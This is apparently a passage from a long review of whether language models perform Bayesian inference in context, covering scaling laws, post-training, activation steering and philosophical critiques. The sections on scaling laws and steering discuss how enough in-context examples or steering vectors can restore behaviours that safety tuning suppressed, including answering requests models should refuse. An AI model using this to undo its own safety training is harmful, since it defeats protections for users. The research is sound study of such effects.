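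The probes are imperfect, so some of the apparent error in the model's beliefs may come from decoding them inaccurately. The error in a decoded belief also did not predict how far the model's choice probabilities were from the program's. In this task, the researchers could not tell whether a wrong belief came from misjudging what a choice implied or from combining several choices incorrectly.

### Prior, likelihood or combination

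When models answer without written reasoning, the evidence most clearly suggests that they combine priors and likelihoods incorrectly. In ProteinWorld, the prompt contained the prior and the distributions, but the models still got the posterior wrong. In Twenty Questions, their answers differed from a calculation based on their own likelihoods, and the weights that Li and colleagues measured depended on how the same evidence was formatted. Models also have poor priors, such as a preference for heads, but these matter mainly when the prompt contains little evidence.

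When a problem specifies a prior and a likelihood, reasoning largely corrects the model's errors in combining them. Most real questions specify neither, so the model must estimate both, and those estimates become the weak point. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways for a model to revise its probabilities. Some gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, but others that behaved like learned rules of thumb often did better on the final task. If exact arithmetic on a model's own probabilities gives worse results, those probabilities must be wrong.

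In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B misused both the evidence and the prior in poker. Its beliefs about an opponent's hand were closer to a calculation from the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions, so it updated too little on those actions. It also neglected base rates, giving weak hands a probability of only 17%.

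Likelihoods are especially hard to judge when pieces of evidence depend on one another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can apply Bayes' rule explicitly, with a language model rating from 0 to 10 how typical new evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Multiplying the ratios of these ratings as if the evidence were independent counts any overlapping evidence twice. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.25 and two independent news reports each make it three times as likely in odds terms, its probability rises to 0.75. If the second report merely repeats the first, the correct probability is 0.50. A model that updates less than its own likelihood ratios imply will therefore sometimes be closer to the correct probability.

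## Bayesian scaling laws and forecasting changes in behaviour

If a model revises its task posterior after every example, its prior and likelihoods determine its whole learning curve, meaning the probability it gives to the right answer after any given number of examples. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for this curve and fits it to measurements. Developers train models to avoid certain behaviours, but a long enough series of examples can bring those behaviours back, and a good formula could forecast how many examples that takes.

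### The learning curve and its threshold

Suppose a prompt comes from either a target task or a default task, with prior probabilities $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. Each example has probability $P^+$ under the target task and $P^-$ under the default. If the examples are independent given the task, each one multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p(\text{target}\mid n\text{ examples})}{p(\text{default}\mid n\text{ examples})}=\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{n}$$

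The probability of the next example is the average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by the task posterior. Arora and colleagues also replace $n$ by $Kn$, where the efficiency coefficient $K$ is the number of full Bayesian updates that one example is worth:

$$p(\text{next}\mid n)=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}$$

The stated justification for $K$ is that an example can contain several tokens and that some examples are more informative than others. An exact Bayesian learner with correctly measured likelihoods would have $K=1$.

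The posterior for the target task passes one half when the evidence cancels the prior odds, which happens at

$$n^*=\frac{\ln(\rho^-/\rho^+)}{K\ln(P^+/P^-)}$$

Take $K=1$, $P^+=0.8$ and $P^-=0.4$, so that each example doubles the odds in favour of the target task:

| Examples | Posterior, prior 1% | Next example, prior 1% | Posterior, prior 0.01% | Next example, prior 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
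| 0 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.013 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

With a prior of 1%, the odds against the target task are 99 to 1, and seven examples that each double the odds in its favour raise its posterior above one half. With a prior of 0.01%, the odds against it are 9,999 to 1, and it takes 14 examples. Making the task a hundred times less probable beforehand therefore only doubles the number of examples needed. The prior would have to be below about $10^{-30}$ to keep the posterior below one half through 100 such examples. Weakening the evidence has a much larger effect. If each example multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, a prior of 1% would require 49 examples instead of 7.

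### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues built from five hidden Markov models. They compared it with a power law, in which the gap between the curve and its final level shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, and with two S-shaped alternatives. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average measured probability.

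When they fitted each formula to a whole curve, the errors were almost identical, between 0.027 and 0.028. Forecasting is a harder test, so they also fitted each formula to the first part of a curve and measured its error on the rest. The table averages their results over five network sizes:

| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
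| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law had a clear lead only with the shortest starting segment, and that lead depended on how the researchers simplified the law. With five tasks, the full version has a separate likelihood for every pair of tasks, 31 parameters in all, and its error when forecasting from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of any formula. The version in the table cuts this to 16 parameters by assuming that each task gives the same probability to examples from all the other tasks. A different way of merging the parameters gave an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law's.

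The fitted parameters are better evidence for the Bayesian reading than the errors are, because they can be checked against what is known about the tasks, unlike the parameters of a power law. The estimated task prior was roughly uniform, which matches the training data, where the five hidden Markov models were equally common. The efficiency coefficient also rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more information about the task.

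Arora and colleagues then fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights. The tests covered reasoning, general knowledge, personality traits and requests that safety-trained models are supposed to refuse. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, the researchers say only that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, and do not claim that the models are Bayesian learners.

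These averages combine tests with very different errors. On the personality tests, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.02. On the refusal test, its error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21 across the seven models, and an error above 1 is larger than the average probability being predicted. The other formulas did about as badly there. All the fits to real models used the whole curve, so they don't test whether the law can forecast behaviour on long prompts from behaviour on short ones.

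### Identical examples and two tasks

The derivation treats every example in a prompt as identical. Real examples differ, and their average probability does not determine how much evidence a series of them provides. Suppose every example has probability 0.8 under the target task, while under the default task half of the examples have probability 0.8 and half have 0.2. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.6, so the law with $K=1$ and a prior of 1% puts the threshold at 10 examples. But one example of each kind multiplies the odds in favour of the target task by 4, which is equivalent to doubling them with each example, so the true threshold is about 7. A fitted $K$ of about 1.5 would correct the error. Fitting $K$ makes the law more flexible, but $K$ then reflects both the model's efficiency and the variety of the examples.

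The other simplification is to treat everything except the target as a single default task. With three tasks, behaviour can shift twice. Suppose the default task has a prior of about 99% and gives each example a probability of 0.2. A partly similar task has a prior of 1% and gives each example 0.4. The target has a prior of one in a million and gives each example 0.8. The middle task overtakes the default after 7 examples, and the target overtakes the middle task after 14. After ten examples the predicted probability is 0.42, and someone fitting a two-task law to the curve so far could easily conclude that it was levelling off.

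### What post-training changes

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, could suppress a behaviour by lowering the prior of the corresponding task, or by damaging what the model knows about the task. If it only lowers the prior, enough examples in the prompt would restore the behaviour in full.

Arora and colleagues tested this on their small networks by continuing to train them on text from only one of the five hidden Markov models. Past a certain amount of extra training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured task, and this took more training in larger networks. Small amounts of extra training changed the prior strongly but the probabilities within each task much less. A second method, which trains a network to prefer one kind of text over another, did more damage, lowering the probabilities within every task, including the favoured one, and making the curves harder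 to fit with any of the formulas.

"Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning" compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had a lower fitted prior for the unwanted behaviours, but its posterior still rose close to 1 as examples accumulated. The paper concludes that tuning reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learns it from examples.

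Their own parameter estimates support only part of that conclusion:

| Test | Efficiency $K$ before tuning | Efficiency $K$ after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.015 | 0.035 |

On the personality tests, $K$ fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value, while on the refusal test it more than doubled. $P^+$, the probability that each task gives to its own examples, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1 on the personality tests and fell from 0.85 to 0.39 on the refusal test. Examples shift the odds at a speed of $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$, so the changes in $K$ and $P^+$ may partly cancel. If $P^-$ were 0.4 in both versions, the speed on the Machiavellianism test would be 0.070 before tuning and 0.061 after it. The paper does not list the fitted values of $P^-$, so we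 cannot tell from its tables whether the speed changed. The evidence is stronger that enough examples eventually overcome the tuning.

Other research from 2026 is mixed. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) post-trained small transformers under controlled conditions and found that the data shifted the prior implied by the networks' predictions, while the training objective changed how sharp the predictions were. When a network had stopped responding to evidence for a richer kind of rule, the researchers could still decode the response from its activations and largely restore it. But *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that heavier post-training makes models harder to steer towards different perspectives through the prompt. A lower prior would have this effect at any fixed prompt length, so only a full learning curve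 can show whether the model also gives less weight to the evidence.

### Why measured curves can look like power laws

In the two-task model, the posterior for the wrong task shrinks exponentially once the right task is clearly more probable. With a likelihood ratio of 2, it roughly halves with every example. In many experiments, predictions improve more slowly. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), for example, fits power laws to the loss of LLaMA-13B as the time series in its prompt gets longer.

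Averaging over questions of different difficulty can produce a power law from exponential curves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in models that make repeated independent attempts at a problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. But if $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance of failure is

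$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is a power law. After many attempts, the average consists almost entirely of the few problems on which the model very rarely succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ when the density of problems near $p=0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. In data from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, each problem followed an exponential and the average followed a power law.

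The same arithmetic applies to examples in a prompt. Let $u$ be the inverse of the likelihood ratio for a given question, so that the odds of the wrong task after $n$ examples are $u^n$ if the priors are equal. If $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, the average of $u^n$ is $1/(n+1)$. A plot of the average will therefore show a power law, even if the model follows Bayes' rule exactly on every question.

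Exact Bayesian inference can also give a power law on a single question, if the possible tasks form a continuous range. Laplace's rule, for example, gives tails a probability of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ heads in a row. A power law is therefore evidence against a model with two sharply different tasks, but not against Bayesian inference in general.

The shapes are also hard to tell apart in practice. Arora and colleagues note that a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of $n$ is almost the same function as the bounded power law, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence about how the model reached its predictions.

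### Combining examples with steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. A common way to find the vector is to subtract the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior while examples supply the evidence. For $N$ examples and a steering vector of strength $m$, their formula for the log posterior odds of the target behaviour is

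$$\ln\frac{p(\text{target})}{p(\text{default})}=\underbrace{b}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{a\,m}_{\text{steering}}+\underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}}_{\text{examples}}$$

When $\alpha=0$ and there is no steering, this is the posterior in Arora and colleagues' law, with $\gamma=K\ln(P^+/P^-)$. The parameter $\alpha$ discounts the evidence from examples just as Wurgaft and colleagues discounted training data. In both cases the discount is based on observation, not derived from Bayes' theorem.

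Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the threshold is 36 examples. Steering towards the behaviour lowers the threshold to 16 at strength 1 and to 4 at strength 2, while steering away from it at strength 1 raises the threshold to 64. Small changes near the threshold have large effects. With 16 examples, the probability of the behaviour is 12% without steering and 88% at strength 2.

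With the discount, lowering the prior suppresses a behaviour for many more examples. If the first example still doubles the odds but $\alpha$ is 0.5, the posterior passes one half after 44 examples for a prior of 1% and after 177 for a prior of 0.01%, compared with 7 and 14 without the discount. A prior of about one in a thousand would keep the posterior at or below one half for 100 examples, whereas without the discount the prior would have to be about $10^{-30}$. Whether post-training can keep a behaviour suppressed throughout a long prompt therefore depends heavily on $\alpha$.

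### How accurate the predictions are

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality traits and attitudes that the model normally rejects. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, fitted the four parameters separately for each set, and then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. For the threshold $N^*$, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B switched behaviour after far fewer examples, and the formula fitted it equally well. For traits that the model already tended to show, the correlation fell to 0.87.

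These numbers are impressive for a formula with four parameters, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to prompts of every length at the remaining strengths. The test shows that the formula can fill gaps between strengths, not that it can predict a switch at 100 examples from prompts with ten. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, so the formula describes typical behaviour and may miss when a particular conversation changes. Many of the measured probabilities are close to 1, where a high correlation is easy to achieve.

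Forecasting from short prompts is sensitive to small errors. The formula for $N^*$ raises the ratio of prior to evidence to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$, so overestimating that ratio by 10% overestimates the threshold by 21% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by 61% if $\alpha$ is 0.8. The early part of the curve helps only someone who can see the model's probabilities. In the example with a prior of 0.01%, the posterior rises sixteenfold over the first four examples, but only to 0.16%. Someone who could only sample the model's answers would need hundreds of samples to see the behaviour once.

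The formula also has a limited range. Llama's response to steering followed the predicted S-shape up to a strength of about 3 for some traits and 1.5 for others. At higher strengths, its answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. Steering worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

### Does steering really change a prior?

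An S-shaped response to steering is weak evidence for beliefs inside the model, because the softmax that turns scores into probabilities can produce one by itself. Adding a constant to a score multiplies its probability by an exponential factor before rescaling. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this effect in a simplified model without invoking priors. Steering also shifted the log odds by about the same amount regardless of the number of examples. This result is more informative because the softmax does not guarantee it when the steering vector is added at an early layer.

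A change of prior should also persist, because new evidence adds to the log odds without erasing the shift. In the coin-flip experiments of Li and colleagues, the effect of a one-time change to the activations did not persist in this way. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has a constant steering term, so it does not cover one-time changes.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, extended the formula to two competing hypotheses. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a grid or a ring, and assumed that each structure's log prior falls with the number of bits needed to describe it, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted prior was lower for the grid. But two parameters determine the two priors, so the fit could have matched any pair of values. Testing the complexity penalty would need more structures. When walks on the two structures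 alternated in the same prompt, the model's activations represented both at once. Replacing late-layer activations with those from a prompt about the other structure shifted the predictions towards that structure, eventually even for transitions the prompt had never shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies transitions it has already seen.

Sudden changes in behaviour can be forecast without a Bayesian formula. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) calculates the tipping point from how strongly the vectors for the conversation, the desirable output and the undesirable output align. Across six models, this calculation correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, after leaving out two that were too close to the boundary.

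## Whether the Bayesian account explains in-context learning

Formulas built from a prior and a likelihood can predict when a language model's behaviour will change, but so can non-Bayesian formulas. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the Bayesian account explains in-context learning or only describes it. One objection to the account as a whole is that every possible predictor counts as Bayesian under some prior, so calling a model Bayesian explains nothing. Another is that the account restates the training objective without naming a mechanism.

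### A prior for every predictor

Given any text, a next-token model defines a probability distribution over the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence, so the model also defines a distribution over complete sequences of any given length. We can treat each complete sequence as a separate task that produces that sequence with certainty, and set its prior probability to the probability the model gives it. Bayesian inference with this prior reproduces the model's next-token probabilities exactly. Every next-token model is therefore Bayesian under some prior, so calling a model Bayesian can't explain why some models learn in context and others don't.

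Even a lookup table qualifies. Suppose someone picks three numbers at random for two coin flips: the chance of heads is 0.5 on the first flip, 0.2 after a head and 0.9 after a tail. The four possible sequences become four tasks:

| Task | Prior | Posterior after a head | Posterior after a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Head, tail | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 |
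| Tail, head | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tail, tail | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |

After a head, Bayes' theorem gives another head a probability of 0.2, the same number used to build the prior. The prior consists of four probabilities that must add up to one, so it has three free numbers, as many as the lookup table has entries. For 20 flips, both have 1,048,575. Such a prior restates the lookup table, and knowing some of the entries doesn't help predict the rest. The uniform prior over a coin's bias has no free numbers, and it determines all 1,048,575 entries through Laplace's rule.

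The objection is correct about the claim that some prior reproduces a model's predictions. It does not apply to the claim that the predictions match those of a particular prior chosen before seeing them, because almost every lookup table would fail that test. Even without a fixed prior, restricting the kind of task makes failure possible. For example, no prior over coins can produce the lookup table, because any such prior makes the flips exchangeable, while the table gives head-then-tail a probability of 0.40 and tail-then-head 0.45.

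*Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2024) proposes a measure of how close a prediction rule is to being implicitly Bayesian, which would be pointless if every rule were already Bayesian. It also proves that agents whose rules are not implicitly Bayesian are easy to exploit in betting. For example, someone who knows that the flips are independent could use the lookup table's prices to buy a bet on head-then-tail for 0.40 and sell one on tail-then-head for 0.45. The two bets are equally likely to pay out, so the bettor gains 0.05 on average.

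### What each version rules out

The Bayesian account is really a family of claims, and they differ in what could refute them:

| Claim about the model | What would refute it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions are Bayesian under some prior over some tasks | Nothing | Cannot fail |
| They are Bayesian under some prior over tasks that generate examples independently | Dependence on order, or drift as the model continues its own data | Failed in the language models that Falck and colleagues tested |
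| The prior is the list of training tasks | Good predictions on new tasks | Held for short lists, failed for long ones |
| The prior is the wide distribution behind the list | Predictions tuned to the listed tasks | Held for long lists, failed for short ones |
| The predictions mix those of both priors, according to training time and complexity | A switch at the wrong time | Held approximately in small networks, on training tasks |
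| Updates match the model's own prior and likelihood | Updates of the wrong size | Right direction, but usually less than half the required size |
| The network stores a posterior and uses it | No change in predictions when researchers alter the stored posterior | Held for the hidden states of simple processes |

The Bayesian account explains neither memorisation nor generalisation if we choose the prior after seeing the outcome, using the training list when a network memorises and the wide distribution when it generalises. The simplicity-bias model of Wurgaft and colleagues avoids this problem because it predicts which prior a network will follow.

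The task prior of large language models is unknown, and the proof for mixtures of hidden Markov models does not supply it. The philosophy paper *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### The earlier dispute about human minds

Psychologists have already argued over whether Bayesian models of people explain anything. In 2011 Jones and Love criticised what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour from the environment and the task with little attention to what happens in the head. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody held this view, and that Bayesian researchers study algorithms and neural implementation and compare rival models.

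Bowers and Davis (2012) argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that Bayesian explanations can be trivial, because a modeller can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility function (which states how much each outcome is worth) until the model fits. They argued that if the data had come out differently, another Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion that people are nearly optimal. One example is a model of how people see motion. Its designers added a function that converts actual contrast into perceived contrast, which brought the model closer to human performance but was not part of their theory.

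Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) separate models from frameworks in their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and it can be productive or unproductive but not refuted. They say the same of the germ theory of disease. They also describe how to avoid arbitrary priors by measuring the prior separately. In one study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected data on how the predicted quantities are actually distributed and derived the model's predictions from those data.

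This reply answered part of the criticism. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) agreed that a framework should be judged by whether it is productive, and said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than others. But they still argued that Bayesian modellers rarely compare their models with serious non-Bayesian alternatives, and that a good fit is weak evidence for the chosen prior because a different prior and likelihood might fit equally well.

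The two sides' explanations were sometimes compatible. People often choose between options in proportion to how often each is rewarded, although always choosing the best one would earn more rewards. Bowers and Davis explained this with a simple habit of repeating a choice until it fails. Griffiths and colleagues replied that in many experiments people's responses match the posterior distribution of a Bayesian model rather than the frequency of reward, and that an algorithm based on a similar habit can draw samples from a posterior. If people use such an algorithm, the habit is the mechanism and the Bayesian model describes what it achieves.

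Critics of Bayesian models of human cognition object that the priors are arbitrary. Research on small transformers can avoid this problem, because experimenters can write the prior as a program and train a network on it, which they can't do with people. Critics also ask for comparisons with non-Bayesian models, and this demand is harder to meet. When Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian learning curve with three non-Bayesian curves on real language models, it fitted no better. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* identifies two further problems, the selection of tasks and the selection of models, and both occur here. Balcells and colleagues chose random processes that their language models could predict well, and the Bayesian learning curve gave the best forecasts only after one of several possible simplifications.

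### Explanation without a mechanism

The second objection is that describing a trained model as approximating the posterior predictive distribution amounts to saying that training worked. Training lowers the log loss, and by the theorems about log loss, the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest. The description doesn't explain how attention layers produce the answer, and it would be equally true of any other architecture that reached the same loss.

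Griffiths and colleagues defend this type of explanation with a comparison that goes back to David Marr. Aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly without describing muscle or bone. It specifies what any wing has to do, which explains why wings have the properties they have. Griffiths and colleagues call such an explanation teleological, meaning that it explains a behaviour by the function it serves, and they stress that it doesn't imply that people carry out Bayesian calculations. Philosophers and psychologists often call this an "as if" explanation.

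The Bayesian account is easier to justify for trained networks than for people. As Bowers and Davis point out, evolution may produce solutions that are only good enough, and nobody knows exactly what it selected for. A network's training objective is explicit, and gradient descent pushes the network towards it at every step, so an optimal solution is a reasonable first guess about what training will produce.

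The account also adds information beyond the training objective, which all next-token models share. The function that minimises the objective depends on the task prior and has to be worked out. For linear regression, it is ridge regression with a particular penalty, which can't be read off the formula for squared loss. Bowers and Davis say that a Bayesian model would make an important contribution if it found a counterintuitive solution or made a new prediction that other models miss. Feder and Urbanke's experiments come close to that standard. When they shuffled the symbols, their Bayesian predictor, built from the training prior alone, failed by almost exactly as much as the transformer. Few other theories would have predicted a failure of that size. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise predicted their networks' outputs without looking at the weights. They used rational analysis, a method from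 cognitive science that treats behaviour as the best adaptation available to a learner with limited resources.

The Bayesian account can't explain departures from the optimum. Griffiths and colleagues concede that a correct description of the mechanism should fit the data better than a correct description of the function, because only a description of the mechanism includes its limits. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) give a clear example in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They tested transformers on polynomials without noise, where the examples determine the function completely, so a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers the polynomial would make no errors. The transformers broke down when the test distribution differed from the training distribution.

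Their experiments point to two causes in the architecture. The network's output levels off at a fixed maximum, which they link to the last normalisation step, and its attention concentrates on a few examples and neglects the rest. No prior over polynomials would predict a ceiling on the output. A similar ceiling may partly explain why the regression network of Garg and colleagues failed when they tripled the size of the inputs, since the correct outputs also tripled.

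The claim that a network represents a posterior, rather than just behaving as if it did, needs a test. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, argue that earlier research on probabilistic representations in trained networks lacked clear criteria for identifying them. As their title suggests, activations can contain all the information that determines the posterior without representing it. A network that only copied the prompt into its activations would have this information, because the posterior can be calculated from the prompt. Balcells and colleagues provide stronger evidence than decoding alone, because they altered the decoded probabilities and the predictions changed.

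### Where the training data give no guidance

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that we can infer little from a low training loss about how a model will behave on prompts unlike its training data. Next-token models are non-identifiable, meaning that two of them can have almost the same loss and still behave differently on other text.

A research note, *A Research Question*, gives an example. Each training sequence is made up of As and Bs, and the frequency of A is either 2/3 or 1/3. The test sequence comes from a source where it is 1/2. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 source, and each B halves them. After 54 As and 46 Bs the odds are 2⁸, or 256 to 1, so an exact Bayesian predictor gives A a probability of about 0.67. Its expected loss is 0.058 nats above the minimum. A predictor that ignored the evidence and kept the two sources equally probable would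 give A its true probability of 0.5.

A transformer trained on these sequences might reproduce the Bayesian error, avoid it or do something much worse. Fewer than one in a hundred training sequences of 100 symbols, and practically none of 1,000 symbols, would be so evenly balanced, so training does little to determine which of these happens.

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in small-scale experiments, transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single task. It compares this to tempered Bayesian inference, which uses an α-posterior, where the likelihood is raised to a power α below one. With a power of 0.1, the odds in the example above would be only 1.7 to 1 and the prediction 0.55, with an excess loss of 0.004 nats. Tempering can therefore help when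 the prior leaves out the true task. Feder and Urbanke's two-coin network behaved similarly on a 40% coin, with a lower loss than the exact predictor.

The other finding is that transformers generalised compositionally, combining things they had learned separately, even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined. For example, suppose the training tasks are reversing a word and writing it in capitals, always without mistakes. If the examples in a prompt are both reversed and in capitals, each task gives them a probability of zero, so the posterior is zero divided by zero. Tempering doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A network that continues the pattern correctly is therefore doing something that inference over the two training tasks can't do.

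Ujváry and colleagues conclude that language models can show rational-looking behaviour that no generalised form of Bayesian inference explains "using only the training data". This restriction leaves a defender of the account free to replace the list of training tasks with a prior over combinations of operations, like the grammar of Hahn and Goyal, which makes the posterior well defined. If the defender picks that prior after seeing the network succeed, the lookup-table objection applies in full. A prior chosen beforehand should predict more than the success, such as how many examples the network needs for each combination.

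*Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a paper on similar experiments, hypothesizes that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture. This may be compatible with the Bayesian account, since an algorithm that can combine any two operations behaves much like a predictor with a prior over their combinations.

### Large-scale tests of in-context learning

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) asked the broader question of whether large language models learn from examples at all. The paper's standard for learning is a version of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner has mastered a task if its error is very likely to stay below a set limit. The usual definition draws the examples and the test items from the same distribution, but de Wynter also requires low error when the two distributions differ.

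The study covered GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, with 1.89 million predictions from each. Its nine tasks were formal problems built from arbitrary symbols, so that knowledge from pretraining would help as little as possible. The prompts contained up to 100 examples. The table gives the best accuracy averaged over the models, along with that of the best conventional method, which was a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour rule or a small neural network:

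| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of a series of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Check a route through a maze | 63% | – |
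| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | – |

De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a perfect learner would score 95%. The comparison gives the conventional methods an advantage because they trained on 2,000 items. The differences between similar tasks are more informative. Finding a pattern and checking a route need the same simple kind of computing machine, but accuracy on the two tasks differs by 31 points.

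Some results are what a Bayesian would expect. When random words replaced the instructions, accuracy started low but came close to that of the normal prompts as the number of examples grew. De Wynter had derived this effect from a formula structured like Bayes' theorem, in which the instructions contribute one factor and each example adds another. Shuffling the examples made little difference on average.

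Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, which de Wynter takes as evidence against the idea that a few are enough. It isn't evidence against the Bayesian account, because a task with a low prior probability normally needs many examples. For instance, a yes-or-no label that is wrong 5% of the time carries at most 0.49 nats of information about the rule, so even an ideal Bayesian would need about 28 labels to pick out one rule among a million equally likely ones.

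Accuracy also fell as the test items moved further from the examples, and it fell more than three times as steeply with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning as with examples alone. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind, because the models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt and miss relations within the data. In one test, GPT-4o did at least as well with examples that all had negative labels as with the normal ones, so the labels can't have been its main source of information.

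This fragility counts against the claim that a prompt can teach a model anything. It doesn't show whether the model is Bayesian, because an exact Bayesian predictor is also fragile when its prior leaves out the true task, and the study did not compare the models with one. The study also excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to score higher but remain brittle and inconsistent across tasks.
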